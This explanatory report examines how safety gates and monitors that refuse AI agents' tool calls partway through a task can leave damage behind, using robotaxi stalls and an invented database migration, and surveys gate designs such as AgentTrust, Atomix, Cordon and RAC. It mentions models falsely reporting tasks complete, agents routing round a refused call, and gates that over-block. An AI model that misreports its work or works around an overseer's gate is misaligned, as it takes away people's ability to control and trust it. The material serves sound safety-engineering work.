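Real queues can be worse than this, because a car may be unable to move even after it gets an answer. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the power cut. The cars in such a jam may have to be freed in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each one separately. Smith also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly can add to the delays caused by the shortage of staff.

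City dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a later city hearing that the same surge in requests had slowed its answers on the hotline. So the surge kept cars standing at junctions and also delayed the calls asking Waymo to move them.

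A gate on AI agents could create the same kind of queue. Suppose 500 agents are updating customer records, each with one record locked, when the service that checks addresses fails. If the gate sends every unchecked address to a human reviewer, hundreds of records may stay locked for hours. The gate should stop agents from starting new records once the queue reaches a set length. It could also have agents check the address before locking the record, so that a waiting agent doesn't keep anyone else from using it.

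### Staying put and clearing the road

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many of the Waymo cars needed to get out of the way. Requiring every car to stand still until remote staff approved a movement would have prevented the dragging, but it would have left even more cars in the road during the power cut. Requiring every car to clear the road as soon as possible would have helped the ambulance but also let the Cruise car move with someone underneath.

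What the car does next therefore has to depend on why it stopped. After a collision, it may be unable to detect a person beneath it, and even a slow movement can do terrible harm, so it makes sense to wait for a human however long that takes. A car that has stopped only because a traffic light is dark has not hit anything, so if no human responds within a minute or so, it could pull over to a clear stretch of kerb, provided its sensors show that the way there is empty.

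Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars there more information about dark traffic lights, so they ask for help less often. In the invented example, cutting requests to one for every 60 minutes of driving would reduce the total to about 13 a minute, and the queue would disappear without extra staff. But people then check fewer of the cars' decisions when junctions are unusually chaotic. The 7,000 crossings in December do not show how safe this is, because they probably include some that remote staff had confirmed.

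Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, to help it respond sooner. In December nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Even an early suspension would not immediately clear the streets, because cars returning to a depot may have to cross more dark junctions.

### Stranded again in July 2026

These changes deal mainly with power cuts, but other events can stop many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of charge and needed towing, and that nobody was hurt. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, also describes cars blocking traffic after running out of charge.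 Waymo blamed congestion, which a setting for dark traffic lights would not have relieved.

San Francisco had asked the state in February to require emergency plans from every robotaxi company, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Companies would have to consult local emergency services about the plans, test them in joint exercises and give cities data on where and for how long their cars had stopped. One of the city's concerns was that stalled cars could block evacuation routes in a major earthquake. Waymo had told the commission in January that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address.

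There is a strong case for testing whole fleets, because a test of one car at one dark junction would have missed the problem in December. As Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

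## What a blocked step leaves behind when a software agent is at work

Everyone can see a robotaxi stalled in the road. The effects of blocking a software agent can be much harder to notice, and they depend on which step the gate refuses. In this section, a mid-sequence block is a refusal that comes after some steps of a task have taken effect but before the rest have.

In an invented example, a shop asks an agent to move its customer database from an old server to a new one. The agent plans seven steps:

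1. Stop new writes, so that nobody can place an order or change an address during the move.
2. Open a port in the new server's firewall to let the data in.
3. Copy the data.
4. Switch the shop's application to the new server, which it reaches through a separate internal connection.
5. Close the port.
6. Resume writes.
7. Delete the old copy.

### The same refusal at seven points

Suppose the gate refuses one of these steps, the agent stops there, and nobody else intervenes:

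| Step the gate refuses | Customers can order | Port | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop writes | Yes | Closed | Nothing has changed |
| 2. Open the port | No | Closed | An outage |
| 3. Copy the data | No | Open | An outage, and an open port to an empty server |
| 4. Switch over | No | Open | An outage, and an open port to a spare copy of the customer data |
| 5. Close the port | No | Open | An outage, an open port to the live database, and a spare copy on the old server |
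| 6. Resume writes | No | Closed | An outage and a spare copy |
| 7. Delete the old copy | Yes | Closed | A spare copy |

Refusing the first or last step does no harm, but refusing any of the other five leaves the shop unable to take orders, and in three of those cases the port is open too. Refusing step 7 leaves a spare copy that takes up storage. Somebody should eventually delete it because it contains personal data, but a few days' delay makes little difference.

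Steps 5 and 6 are closing steps, each of which ends a temporary risk the agent created earlier in the task. Refusing step 5 is the worst outcome in the table, because the open port now leads to the database the shop is using. A gate that refused only that call and let the agent continue might do more lasting damage. The shop would reopen, the old copy would disappear and the job would look finished, so nobody would have a reason to check the firewall.

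A gate that rates each call by how dangerous it looks would probably rate step 7, which deletes an entire customer database, as the most dangerous. That rating is reasonable because the agent cannot undo the deletion, and blocking the step does almost no harm. A firewall change on a server full of customer records also looks dangerous, but blocking that change itself causes the damage.

The agent cannot always undo its changes either. If the gate refuses step 3 or 4, the agent can still restore the shop by closing the port and resuming writes on the old server. But these are the same kinds of call as steps 5 and 6, so a gate that refuses such calls stops the agent from undoing the earlier steps as well as from finishing.

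The task also passes its point of no return at step 6, when writes resume, although the deletion in step 7 is the call that looks irreversible. Until writes resume, the two copies are identical, and the shop can return to the old server without losing anything. Once customers place orders on the new server, going back would lose those orders.

A step can stop partway, though the table treats each one as done or not done. Copying a large database might take 40 minutes, and a time limit could end it halfway. The new server would then hold only some of the customer records, and the application might run on it without error until a missing customer tried to log in. Before switching over, the agent needs to compare the copy with the original, much as an interlocking waits for confirmation of the points' position.

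### Why a gate might allow the port to open and refuse to close it

Published designs for gates show several ways a gate could approve step 2 and then refuse step 5.

Most guardrails in use check each call separately, according to *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which describes an open-source gate of the same name. A guardrail that works this way has no record that the agent opened the port, so it cannot detect that step 5 removes a danger. It may also treat step 5 more strictly than step 2, because the server was empty at step 2 but holds customer data by step 5.

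AgentTrust checks every action before it runs and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. The action runs only if the verdict is allow or warn. A review verdict sends it to a person or a second set of rules. AgentTrust can ask a language model about ambiguous cases, and it returns review if it cannot reach the model or hits an error itself. Yang wrote 13 tests to check that a fault never silently lets an action through.

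This is fail-safe design in the railway sense, and it works well for an action that can wait. But if the gate needs the language model's assessment of step 5 and the model goes offline while the data is copying, the gate holds the call that would close the port, and the port stays open. A comparable signalling fault would be a right-side failure under the European Union rail agency's definition but not under Electropedia's.

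AgentTrust also tracks the order of an agent's actions, to catch attacks made of steps that look harmless separately, such as reading a password file, encoding its contents and sending them to an outside address. A legitimate migration looks a little like this, since the agent opens a port and moves customer records through it. An alert about a sequence can come only after the sequence has begun, so a gate that blocks on such alerts will nearly always block partway through. If the agent really is stealing data, the gate should stop the copying in step 3 but still let the agent close the port in step 5. The best reason to allow step 5 is the same history that makes step 3 suspicious, because it shows that the port was opened.

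Approvals can also expire. For authorised security work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software, recommends checking each sensitive call against an approved scope that includes the target, the action and a time window. If the review times out or is unavailable, the gate should "fail closed" and refuse the call. Suppose a migration gate follows the same rules and the shop has approved firewall changes until 11 pm. If the copying runs late and the closing call arrives at 11:10, the gate refuses it. At Hixon, too, nobody had compared the time the lorry needed with the time available.

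OpenAI also recommends giving the reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to evaluate it, which limits how much a misleading conversation can influence the reviewer. When the action closes something the agent opened earlier, that context must include the opening, because otherwise the reviewer sees only a request to change a firewall.

### Checking the order of steps

American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) proposes checks that do keep a record of earlier steps. In its example of a money transfer, the agent must verify the customer's identity, validate the account and get the transaction approved, in that order, before executing the transfer. Before each call, the control layer checks that the required earlier steps are complete, that the call belongs at this point in the workflow, and that the agent has not exceeded a limit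 on attempts. If the agent tries to transfer the money before approval, the layer rejects the call and names the missing step.

This works much like an interlocking and would prevent some serious mistakes in the migration, such as deleting the old copy before switching the application over. The transfer is also a good case for refusal, because the money has not moved and the customer can wait.

The same checks can make a blocked closing step worse. A careful designer would probably add a rule that writes must not resume while the port is open. If something else then stops step 5, this rule stops step 6 as well, so the open port also prolongs the outage. A limit on attempts has a similar weakness. If a network fault keeps the firewall from responding to the first three closing calls, the fourth may exceed the limit just as the network recovers.

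American Express presents this as a design pattern and reports no test results. Its rules describe what must happen before a step, but the migration also needs rules about what must happen afterward. For instance, once the port is open, the agent must always be able to close it.

### Errors, pauses and ended runs

A gate that refuses a call can return an error to the agent, pause the work until somebody decides, or end the run. The choice matters most at a closing step.

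The agent keeps working after an error. In American Express's design, it can read the reason, complete the missing step, change its plan or pass the problem to a person. This is useful when the agent has made a mistake it can correct. At step 5 it has made no mistake, and there may be no other permitted way to close the port. If the error message were only "firewall changes not allowed", the agent would have nothing to correct. The message should make clear that the port is still open and who can authorise closing it.

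OpenAI's agent software lets developers mark certain tools as needing a person's approval. When the agent calls one, the software pauses the run, records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the run's saved state. After the person approves or rejects the call, the run continues from that state. OpenAI tells developers to store the state if the review may take a while.

The saved state preserves the agent's place in the task, but the shop and the firewall stay as the agent left them. Suppose the shop requires approval for every firewall change and every deletion:

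| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | The agent stops writes and asks to open the port |
| 22:01 | A reviewer approves, then goes home |
| 22:42 | The agent has copied the data and switched the application over |
| 22:43 | The agent asks to close the port, and the run pauses |
| 09:00 | The reviewer returns and approves |

The port was open for almost eleven hours instead of 42 minutes, and customers could not order all night. The run can still resume perfectly. If the reviewer had approved the closing call in advance and the run had paused before step 7, the shop would have traded normally overnight with an extra copy of its data. The software would show either pause as one call waiting for approval.

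Ending the run gives the agent no chance to close what it has opened. In OpenAI's tools, a check on the user's request can trigger a tripwire, which raises an error in the program that started the agent. The example in OpenAI's guide is a customer support agent that should not do mathematics homework. The check runs first, so the tripwire stops the agent before it starts.

Developers can also run this check alongside the agent to save time. OpenAI recommends this only when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work, and recommends running the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. The migration calls for running the check first. If a slow check stopped it after step 2, the program that caught the error would have to close the port and resume writes, and it could do so only if the developer had written code for that.

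A check's position also affects what it can prevent. In OpenAI's tools, checks on the request run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the final answer run only for the agent that produces it. A check on the final answer runs after all seven steps, so it could stop the agent from reporting the migration but could not prevent any part of it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the side effect. This is the right place to stop a bad call, but a check there is also most likely to evaluate the call without information about the rest of the task.

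Coding agents often have several gates. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It has five layers of protection:

- written instructions to the model
- limits on which tools each agent can use
- an approval system with manual, semi-automatic and automatic settings
- checks inside the tools, including a list of dangerous command patterns and time limits
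- scripts written by the user, which can block a call or change its details

The layers work independently, so a dangerous command that gets past one may still be stopped by another. But a closing step also has to get past all of them, and each layer adds another chance of a wrong refusal. OpenDev also logs file changes so that it can reverse them, which would help with a half-edited file but not with a firewall rule on another machine.

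Bui credits Anthropic's Claude Code with leading the move to coding agents of this kind. Claude Code is a separate, closed-source product, so OpenDev's layers don't show how Claude Code handles a refusal.

### What developers tell the models

A model can also decide to stop a task itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because "incomplete actions can sometimes cause more harm than either completing or not starting them". It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation before it starts instead of stopping partway through.

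In the migration, an agent that doubts whether the shop is allowed to move the data should therefore ask before step 1. This is good advice for doubts the agent can foresee, but it helps less with something the agent discovers later. In the example leading up to the surgeon passage, Claude finds evidence of a massive fraud while carrying out a task, and Anthropic recommends the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. In the migration, declining to continue is no longer cautious by step 5. The reason given in the surgeon passage suggests that an agent with new doubts during the copying should close the port and reopen the shop before it stops.

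The constitution also lists actions that Claude must never take, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude can always comply with these prohibitions by refusing to act, because they restrict only its own actions. An interlocking that kept every signal at danger would satisfy its safety rule in the same way. But Anthropic adds that refusal can conflict with Claude's other values and that excessive caution has serious drawbacks. Elsewhere it tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

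The guidance is different when somebody else stops the task. If a person with the proper authority tries to halt an action already under way, Claude may object openly, but Anthropic wants it not to resist by illegitimate means, such as lying or sabotage. A gate installed by the shop presumably carries the shop's authority. So if the gate blocks step 5, the agent should report the open port and ask for permission to close it, rather than look for another command to get round the gate. In its advice on security work, OpenAI likewise tells developers to deny attempts to bypass policy.

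The case for this rule is strong, even though it could leave the port open. A gate cannot easily distinguish an agent that wants to close a port from one that only says so, and the gate is useless if an agent works around refusals whenever it thinks it has a good reason. Under this rule, the gate's designers must provide a permitted way to close the port, because they cannot rely on a well-behaved agent to correct their mistake if they leave it out.

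OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) names controlling side effects as one way to reduce the damage when a model makes a mistake in carrying out a task. It also tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained in March 2026 that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

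For tasks with several steps, it is better to interpret controlling side effects as taking responsibility for what the agent has already changed than as taking as few actions as possible. An agent that minimized its actions would, when in doubt, leave the firewall alone after step 4. But the open port is itself a side effect, and controlling it requires one more action.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human oversight. A refused closing step would often be such a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism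 was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would be an agent that has to choose between leaving a port open and going against a gate's refusal.

### Evidence that blocking usually does no harm

The best evidence against worrying too much about blocked steps comes from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They used software to enforce rules that agents normally receive as written instructions, so that a forbidden call could not run. They tested agents on three existing benchmarks for specialised work, including customer service and medical tasks. With written instructions alone, agents broke the enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. The software checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

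Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try a safe alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. This benefit counts against any general claim that blocking agents makes them worse at their jobs.

It does not settle what happens when a closing step is blocked. One of the rules forbids an airline agent from cancelling a flight the passenger has already taken. Refusing that cancellation leaves the booking unchanged, like refusing step 1 or step 7 of the migration. Feedback also helps only if a safe alternative exists. And a completion rate counts every unfinished task equally, so a migration that never started and one that left the customer database exposed would each count as one failure.

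The difference would be hard to score with most benchmarks. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 61% had no stated requirements for the agent's behaviour and another 24% had only general goals. Without a written rule that the port must be closed by the end, there is no definite basis for marking an open port as a failure.

Yang measures something else, which is how often AgentTrust gives the right verdict. It did so in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios, so about 15 verdicts were wrong. These errors need not all be wrong refusals. But even a much lower rate of wrong refusals adds up over a long task. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 1% of harmless calls, independently of one another, and the agent stops at the first refusal. The chance that it stops at one of steps 2 to 6 is

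0.99 × (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 4.9%

or about one migration in 20. The true figure could be lower, because a gate that allows one firewall change may well allow the next. It could also be higher, because a longer task gives approvals more time to expire.

None of these figures measures how often a mid-sequence block has hurt anyone. The migration example shows how the harm can happen, but it is invented, so it is not evidence that the harm is common.

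To count real incidents, investigators would have to separate this harm from harm that agents cause by their own actions. An agent that cancels the wrong flight causes the damage itself, and a refusal would have prevented it. AgentTrust targets four kinds of failure, all of them things an agent does: destructive actions, exposed passwords, chains of steps that leak data, and disguised commands. A port left open by a refusal fits none of these well, and an investigator might record it as the agent's failure to clean up, since the agent opened the port.

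The gate's records could show the difference. OpenAI recommends logging both the decisions and what happened when the action ran. If the log also included the time of each refusal, an investigator could see that the agent tried to close the port at 22:43 and that the gate held the call until morning. A developer could also look for the problem before an incident by running the migration seven times on test servers, refusing a different step each time, and checking after each run whether customers can order and which ports are open.

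## Software that lets an agent's steps be held back or undone

A gate that can only refuse calls cannot repair the effects of earlier calls. Some software can also hold back an agent's actions until the task is ready, or reverse actions that have already taken effect. Research that long predates AI agents helps explain what these abilities add.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

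In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program step by step and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The monitor has a record of what the program has done but no information about what it will do next. One safety property is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this, the monitor records when the program reads a file and halts the program if it then tries to send a message.

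A monitor can never establish that a program has broken the rule "whatever is opened is later closed", because however long a port has been open, the program might still close it in the next step. Schneider's own example of this kind of rule is that nobody should wait forever to use a shared resource. A deadline makes violations detectable. If a port must close within an hour, a monitor can detect after 61 minutes that the program has broken the rule, but halting the program then still leaves the port open.

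A program may also end at any moment, so a halting monitor has to treat each partial run as if it were complete. Basin et al. (2012) summarise this condition as nothing bad ever happening on a prefix (an opening part) of an acceptable run. If the program must not stop while a port is open, the monitor has to prevent it from opening the port at all. In railway terms, every point where the monitor might halt the program has to be a safe state.

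A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold actions back or insert its own. It could close the port itself when the program ends, or it could record the program's actions without letting them take effect and release them only when the whole sequence is acceptable. A monitor that can do this without limit can enforce some rules about what must eventually happen, including the rule that an opened port must always be closed again. In practice, its ability to hold actions back is limited because it has to simulate their results, and it cannot easily simulate a reply from another company's server.

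### Pairing each step with a way to undo it

Databases usually make a transaction take effect completely or not at all. A long transaction may therefore hold on to data for a long time and delay many shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of smaller ones, called a saga. Each takes effect separately, and other users' work can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution". A compensating transaction is a new action that undoes the effect of an earlier one, such as cancelling a booking.

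Other people may act on the earlier step before its compensation runs. Suppose a saga books the last room in a hotel and cancels the booking 20 minutes later. The hotel gets the room back, but it may have turned another guest away in the meantime. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensation, so the only way to avoid their effects is to hold them back.

### Atomix and the holiday booking

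Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with holding back. Atomix is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. It groups the calls that belong together into a transaction and treats each call according to how easily its effect can be reversed:

| Kind of effect | While the agent works | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a reservation | Takes effect at once | Becomes final | Atomix runs the compensation |
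| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | Waits in a staging area | Takes effect | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Waits at a gate | Goes out | Atomix discards it |

Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares the kind of effect the tool has, the resource it touches and any compensating action. Each of the prototype's 20 adapters needs about 17 lines of these declarations.

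Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a hire car and then emails a confirmation:

1. The agent makes the three reservations. Atomix lets them through immediately, and the agent receives real confirmations.
2. The agent sends the email. Atomix holds it and replies that it is in a queue.
3. Once every call has returned, the program running the agent seals the transaction, which fixes the list of everything it has read or changed. If a tool tries to add something later, Atomix aborts the transaction.
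4. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same reservations to finish. If that work has changed information the agent relied on, Atomix aborts the transaction and schedules a retry.
5. If the developer has supplied a final check, Atomix runs it on the sealed transaction.
6. If the transaction passes, Atomix commits it by sending the email and treating the reservations as final. Otherwise it cancels the reservations, starting with those that depend on others, and discards the email.

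The hotel in this example charges a cancellation fee, so even a successful rollback costs money.

Step 5 is a natural place for a safety gate because the gate can check the whole task at once, and a refusal there automatically starts the cancellations. Atomix does not otherwise check whether a transaction makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions when there was no final check and none when there was one. But the final check runs after the agent has made the reservations, so a gate in step 1 has to stop any reservation that should never happen.

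### How well Atomix recovers

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 customer service tasks from a retail benchmark. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, so a task with ten calls would have about a 3% chance of avoiding every fault (0.7¹⁰). Some calls failed before doing anything, while others took effect but lost their reply, ran twice or timed out. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates and no failed compensations.

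A second test ran 500 trials of a workflow that should have aborted before sending an email, with 100 trials for each of five reasons for aborting.

| Method | Clean successes with 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 17 of 30 (57%) | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 16 of 30 (53%) | 200 |
| Compensation alone, as in a saga | 7% | 400 |
| No recovery method | 0% | 500 |
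| Atomix with the email tool mislabelled | not tested | 300 |

Most of the other methods in the first test also scored between 0% and 7%. Checkpoint replay, which saves the workflow's state and repeats the work from there after a fault, did about as well as Atomix. In a larger comparison with a 10% fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint replay in 61, a difference too small to show that either method is better.

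The methods differ more clearly in the email test. Checkpoint replay can restore the agent's records but cannot recall an email, and repeating the work may send another. Atomix released no invalid emails. Two other methods also released none, but they needed roughly two to three times as much code per tool. Every method sent all 500 valid emails in a matching test, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking everything.

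Atomix depends on correct labels, as the last row shows. If a developer labels an email tool as reversible, Atomix sends the email immediately and can't retrieve it. Describing the resource a tool touches too broadly makes agents wait unnecessarily, like a right-side failure on the railway. If the description is too narrow, two agents can change the same order without either waiting for the other, which happened in 66 of 200 trials.

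### Cordon and the outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more of the agent's work. It applies file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent reads from this copy, so it can build on its own edits while the real files stay unchanged. Cordon puts messages and other outward actions in an outbox, and records which earlier results each new step depends on. At the end it checks everything together, then either applies the file changes to the real workspace and releases the outbox, or discards both.

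In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team. Each call looks reasonable by itself, and the message might reveal something secret without repeating the key exactly. Cordon records that the message came from a result containing a secret, so it can block the message before anyone receives it. AgentTrust usually finds such a sequence after the earlier steps have taken effect, whereas Cordon still holds them in the shadow copy or the outbox and can discard them.

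An action waiting in an outbox cannot return a real result. An agent cannot copy data through a port that has not opened, or quote a booking reference that the hotel has not issued. Opening the port and booking the hotel can both be reversed, so Atomix would let them run immediately. The outbox is better suited to steps at the end of a task, such as notifying people, because nothing else depends on their results.

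Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent took the risky action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows covered five kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to address, so this result may not extend to other kinds.

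They also compared three ways of responding to a risk:

| Response | Average time | Model calls | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 s | 162 | 0 |
| Approve | 31.4 s | 119 | 45 |
| Reject | 23.6 s | 125 | 36 |
| A mixture of the two | 31.1 s | 127 | 40 |

Rejecting was fastest because it ended risky tasks before their later steps. This does not make it the best response, since a gate that wrongly stops useful work also saves time. The comparison covers time, model use and approvals but not what each response left behind. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, Cordon succeeded about as often as the unprotected agent (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% for both on the other), so staging the work did not stop agents from finishing it.

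Cordon also undid all local changes after each of 15 deliberately failed runs, and the task could resume every time. Resetting the files with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, typically left 73 differences, because Git does not reset files it isn't tracking. Adding a cleanup command removed most of these, but three of the 15 runs still could not resume because the file permissions were wrong.

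Cordon also lists its changes before committing them, so that it can recover from its own crashes. When it restarts and finds the list, it completes the commit if the staged files still match and rolls back if they do not. If a crash interrupted a command, Cordon requests a manual review because it cannot verify how much of the command ran. The Cambrian signalling computer, by contrast, restarted without its speed restrictions and let trains run.

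### Undoing steps from a log

An existing agent may use tools that have no Atomix adapter. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes an add-on that logs every tool call. If a call fails and the fault may be temporary, RAC retries it. If that does not work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it undoes all the logged actions in reverse order. It then updates the agent's context with an account of what happened, so the agent can decide what to do next.

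RAC has to match tools with the tools that reverse them. A developer can specify that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", or the tool's description can include this. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to find the match.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent and with SagaLLM, a system that uses a language model to plan the whole task and its compensations in advance. On customer service tasks for a telecoms company, RAC succeeded 99% of the time, SagaLLM 100% and the ordinary agent 45%. But the benchmark also counts handing the customer to a human as a success if the agent leaves no unwanted changes, and SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, compared with 99% for RAC.

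In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, with the third booking certain to fail, and then cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With a more capable model, all three failed every time. Three attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that adding a rollback mechanism does not guarantee that earlier steps will be undone.

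If RAC cannot find a compensation, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen, have no opposite, and an error for each would interrupt normal work. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC would also treat it as having no side effects. This is like a railway treating a section of track as empty because it has no track circuit to detect trains.

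RAC's second response to a failure, looking for an alternative, could also weaken a gate. If a gate refuses a payment and RAC treats the refusal as an ordinary error, RAC may ask a model to find another way to make the payment. Developers would need to label refusals separately from errors, so that RAC goes straight to undoing the earlier steps.

### When nobody knows whether a step happened

A timeout can leave it unclear whether a step took effect. If an agent asks a billing service to create an invoice and gets no response, the service may have created the invoice, failed to create it or not yet finished. Trying again could bill the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer unbilled.

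*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps a list of every situation consistent with the evidence so far. Before each action, the software checks the action's effect in all of these situations and rejects it if it would cause a new violation in any of them, even an unlikely one. The remaining choices may include querying the service for its current state, waiting, trying again, taking a compensating action or handing the task to a person.

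The service may accurately report that no invoice exists while the first request is still in progress, and that request could create one a minute later. The report is much stronger evidence that no invoice will appear if the service guarantees to finish or drop any request within, say, two minutes, and that time has passed. Approach locking uses a timer for a similar reason.

Some services accept an idempotency key, a reference that lets them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The agent can then retry safely, but only until the key expires. Compensations can cause the same uncertainty, since a request to cancel the invoice may also time out.

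Zhu and colleagues tested five policies in 37 simulated situations:

| | Stopping immediately | Each of the other four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal met, and the evidence proves it safe | 2 | 28 |
| Goal met by the deadline, proved or not | 9 | 30 |
| Handed to a person | 0 | 6 |
| Situations with a new violation | 0 | 0 |

Stopping immediately did no new harm by the study's definition, but it left far more work undone. The two tasks it completed were already finished at the start. In seven more, the goal was met by the deadline, but the evidence did not prove that it had been met safely, so a person would still have had to investigate. Like the tests by Hong and colleagues, the study counts every unfinished task the same, however much harm leaving it unfinished might do.

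The most elaborate of the four active policies searched several steps ahead, but it completed no more tasks than simple rules did. It took about 9.5 seconds of computing in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for one set of rules, and saved four of 192 simulated fee units.

In a separate test, two small language models chose the actions themselves. They completed 30 of 58 tasks with advice from the planning software and nine without it. The safety check blocked 123 unsafe proposals with advice and 317 without. The models also wrongly reported a task as complete 76 times with advice and 218 times without. These false reports are a good reason to check the service's records before treating a task as finished.

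In both tests, the planning software had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including possible delays and the results of later attempts. Real services rarely provide such a list. If the list omits what a service actually does, the software may approve an unsafe action.

### When the gate blocks the repair

Compensations are tool calls too, so they can fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues set a 30% failure rate for compensations, 557 of 600 transactions still ended cleanly, and Atomix correctly flagged the other 43 so that a person could deal with whatever remained.

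A gate can also refuse a compensation. Suppose the holiday agent has to cancel three reservations. If wrong refusals are independent and occur at the 1% rate used in the migration example, about 3% of rollbacks would leave at least one reservation in place (1 − 0.99³). But the errors may share a cause. If the gate refused the email because it had lost contact with its reviewer, it might refuse all three cancellations for the same reason. The fault that made the rollback necessary would then also prevent it, much as one faulty circuit at Fort Totten stopped a train and left it undetected.

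A gate could avoid this by approving each reservation and its cancellation together, just as it could approve closing a port before the agent opens it. Atomix's adapters make this practical because they specify the compensating action in advance.

Most tests of these systems injected faults, which differ from safety refusals. Retrying may get past a temporary fault, but probably not a refusal. Random faults can hit any call, but a gate is more likely to refuse sensitive ones, such as firewall changes and payments, and their compensations may look just as sensitive. The closest test to a refusal was a veto by the final check, one of the five reasons for aborting in the Atomix email test. Atomix released no emails in those 100 trials, but neither did compensation alone, so the trials don't show an advantage for Atomix. Cordon rejected actions for safety reasons, but in workflows built to contain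 a real risk. These tests therefore don't show what happens when a gate wrongly refuses the closing step of a legitimate task, such as the port closure in the database migration.

A gate could also do more than allow or deny a call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six further responses: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it until a condition is met, or roll back earlier effects. With these options, a gate that flagged the confirmation email could refer it to a person while keeping the reservations, or start cancelling them. Tallam has tested the core software that makes these decisions, but not the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

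## Choosing between stopping at once, stopping in order and finishing

When someone interrupts an agent halfway through a task, a gate can stop everything at once, bring the task to a safe state in a set order, or let the agent finish. Laws and safety tests set different requirements for this choice, and meeting one can mean failing another.

### What laws and tests require

AI developers and governments commonly hold that people should be able to halt an agent safely at any moment and undo what it has done, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. This is hard in the database migration, because nobody can safely freeze it while the port is open or undo it once customers have placed orders on the new server.

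Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". A shop's database migration would probably not count as high-risk, but the same standard is useful there. The Act does not define a safe state. Perez found no definition in the other instruments surveyed either, and none of them sets the order of steps in a stop. Only a Chinese rule on human-like chatbots comes close to specifying what to preserve. It requires providers to store the records when they shut down a service over a major security threat.

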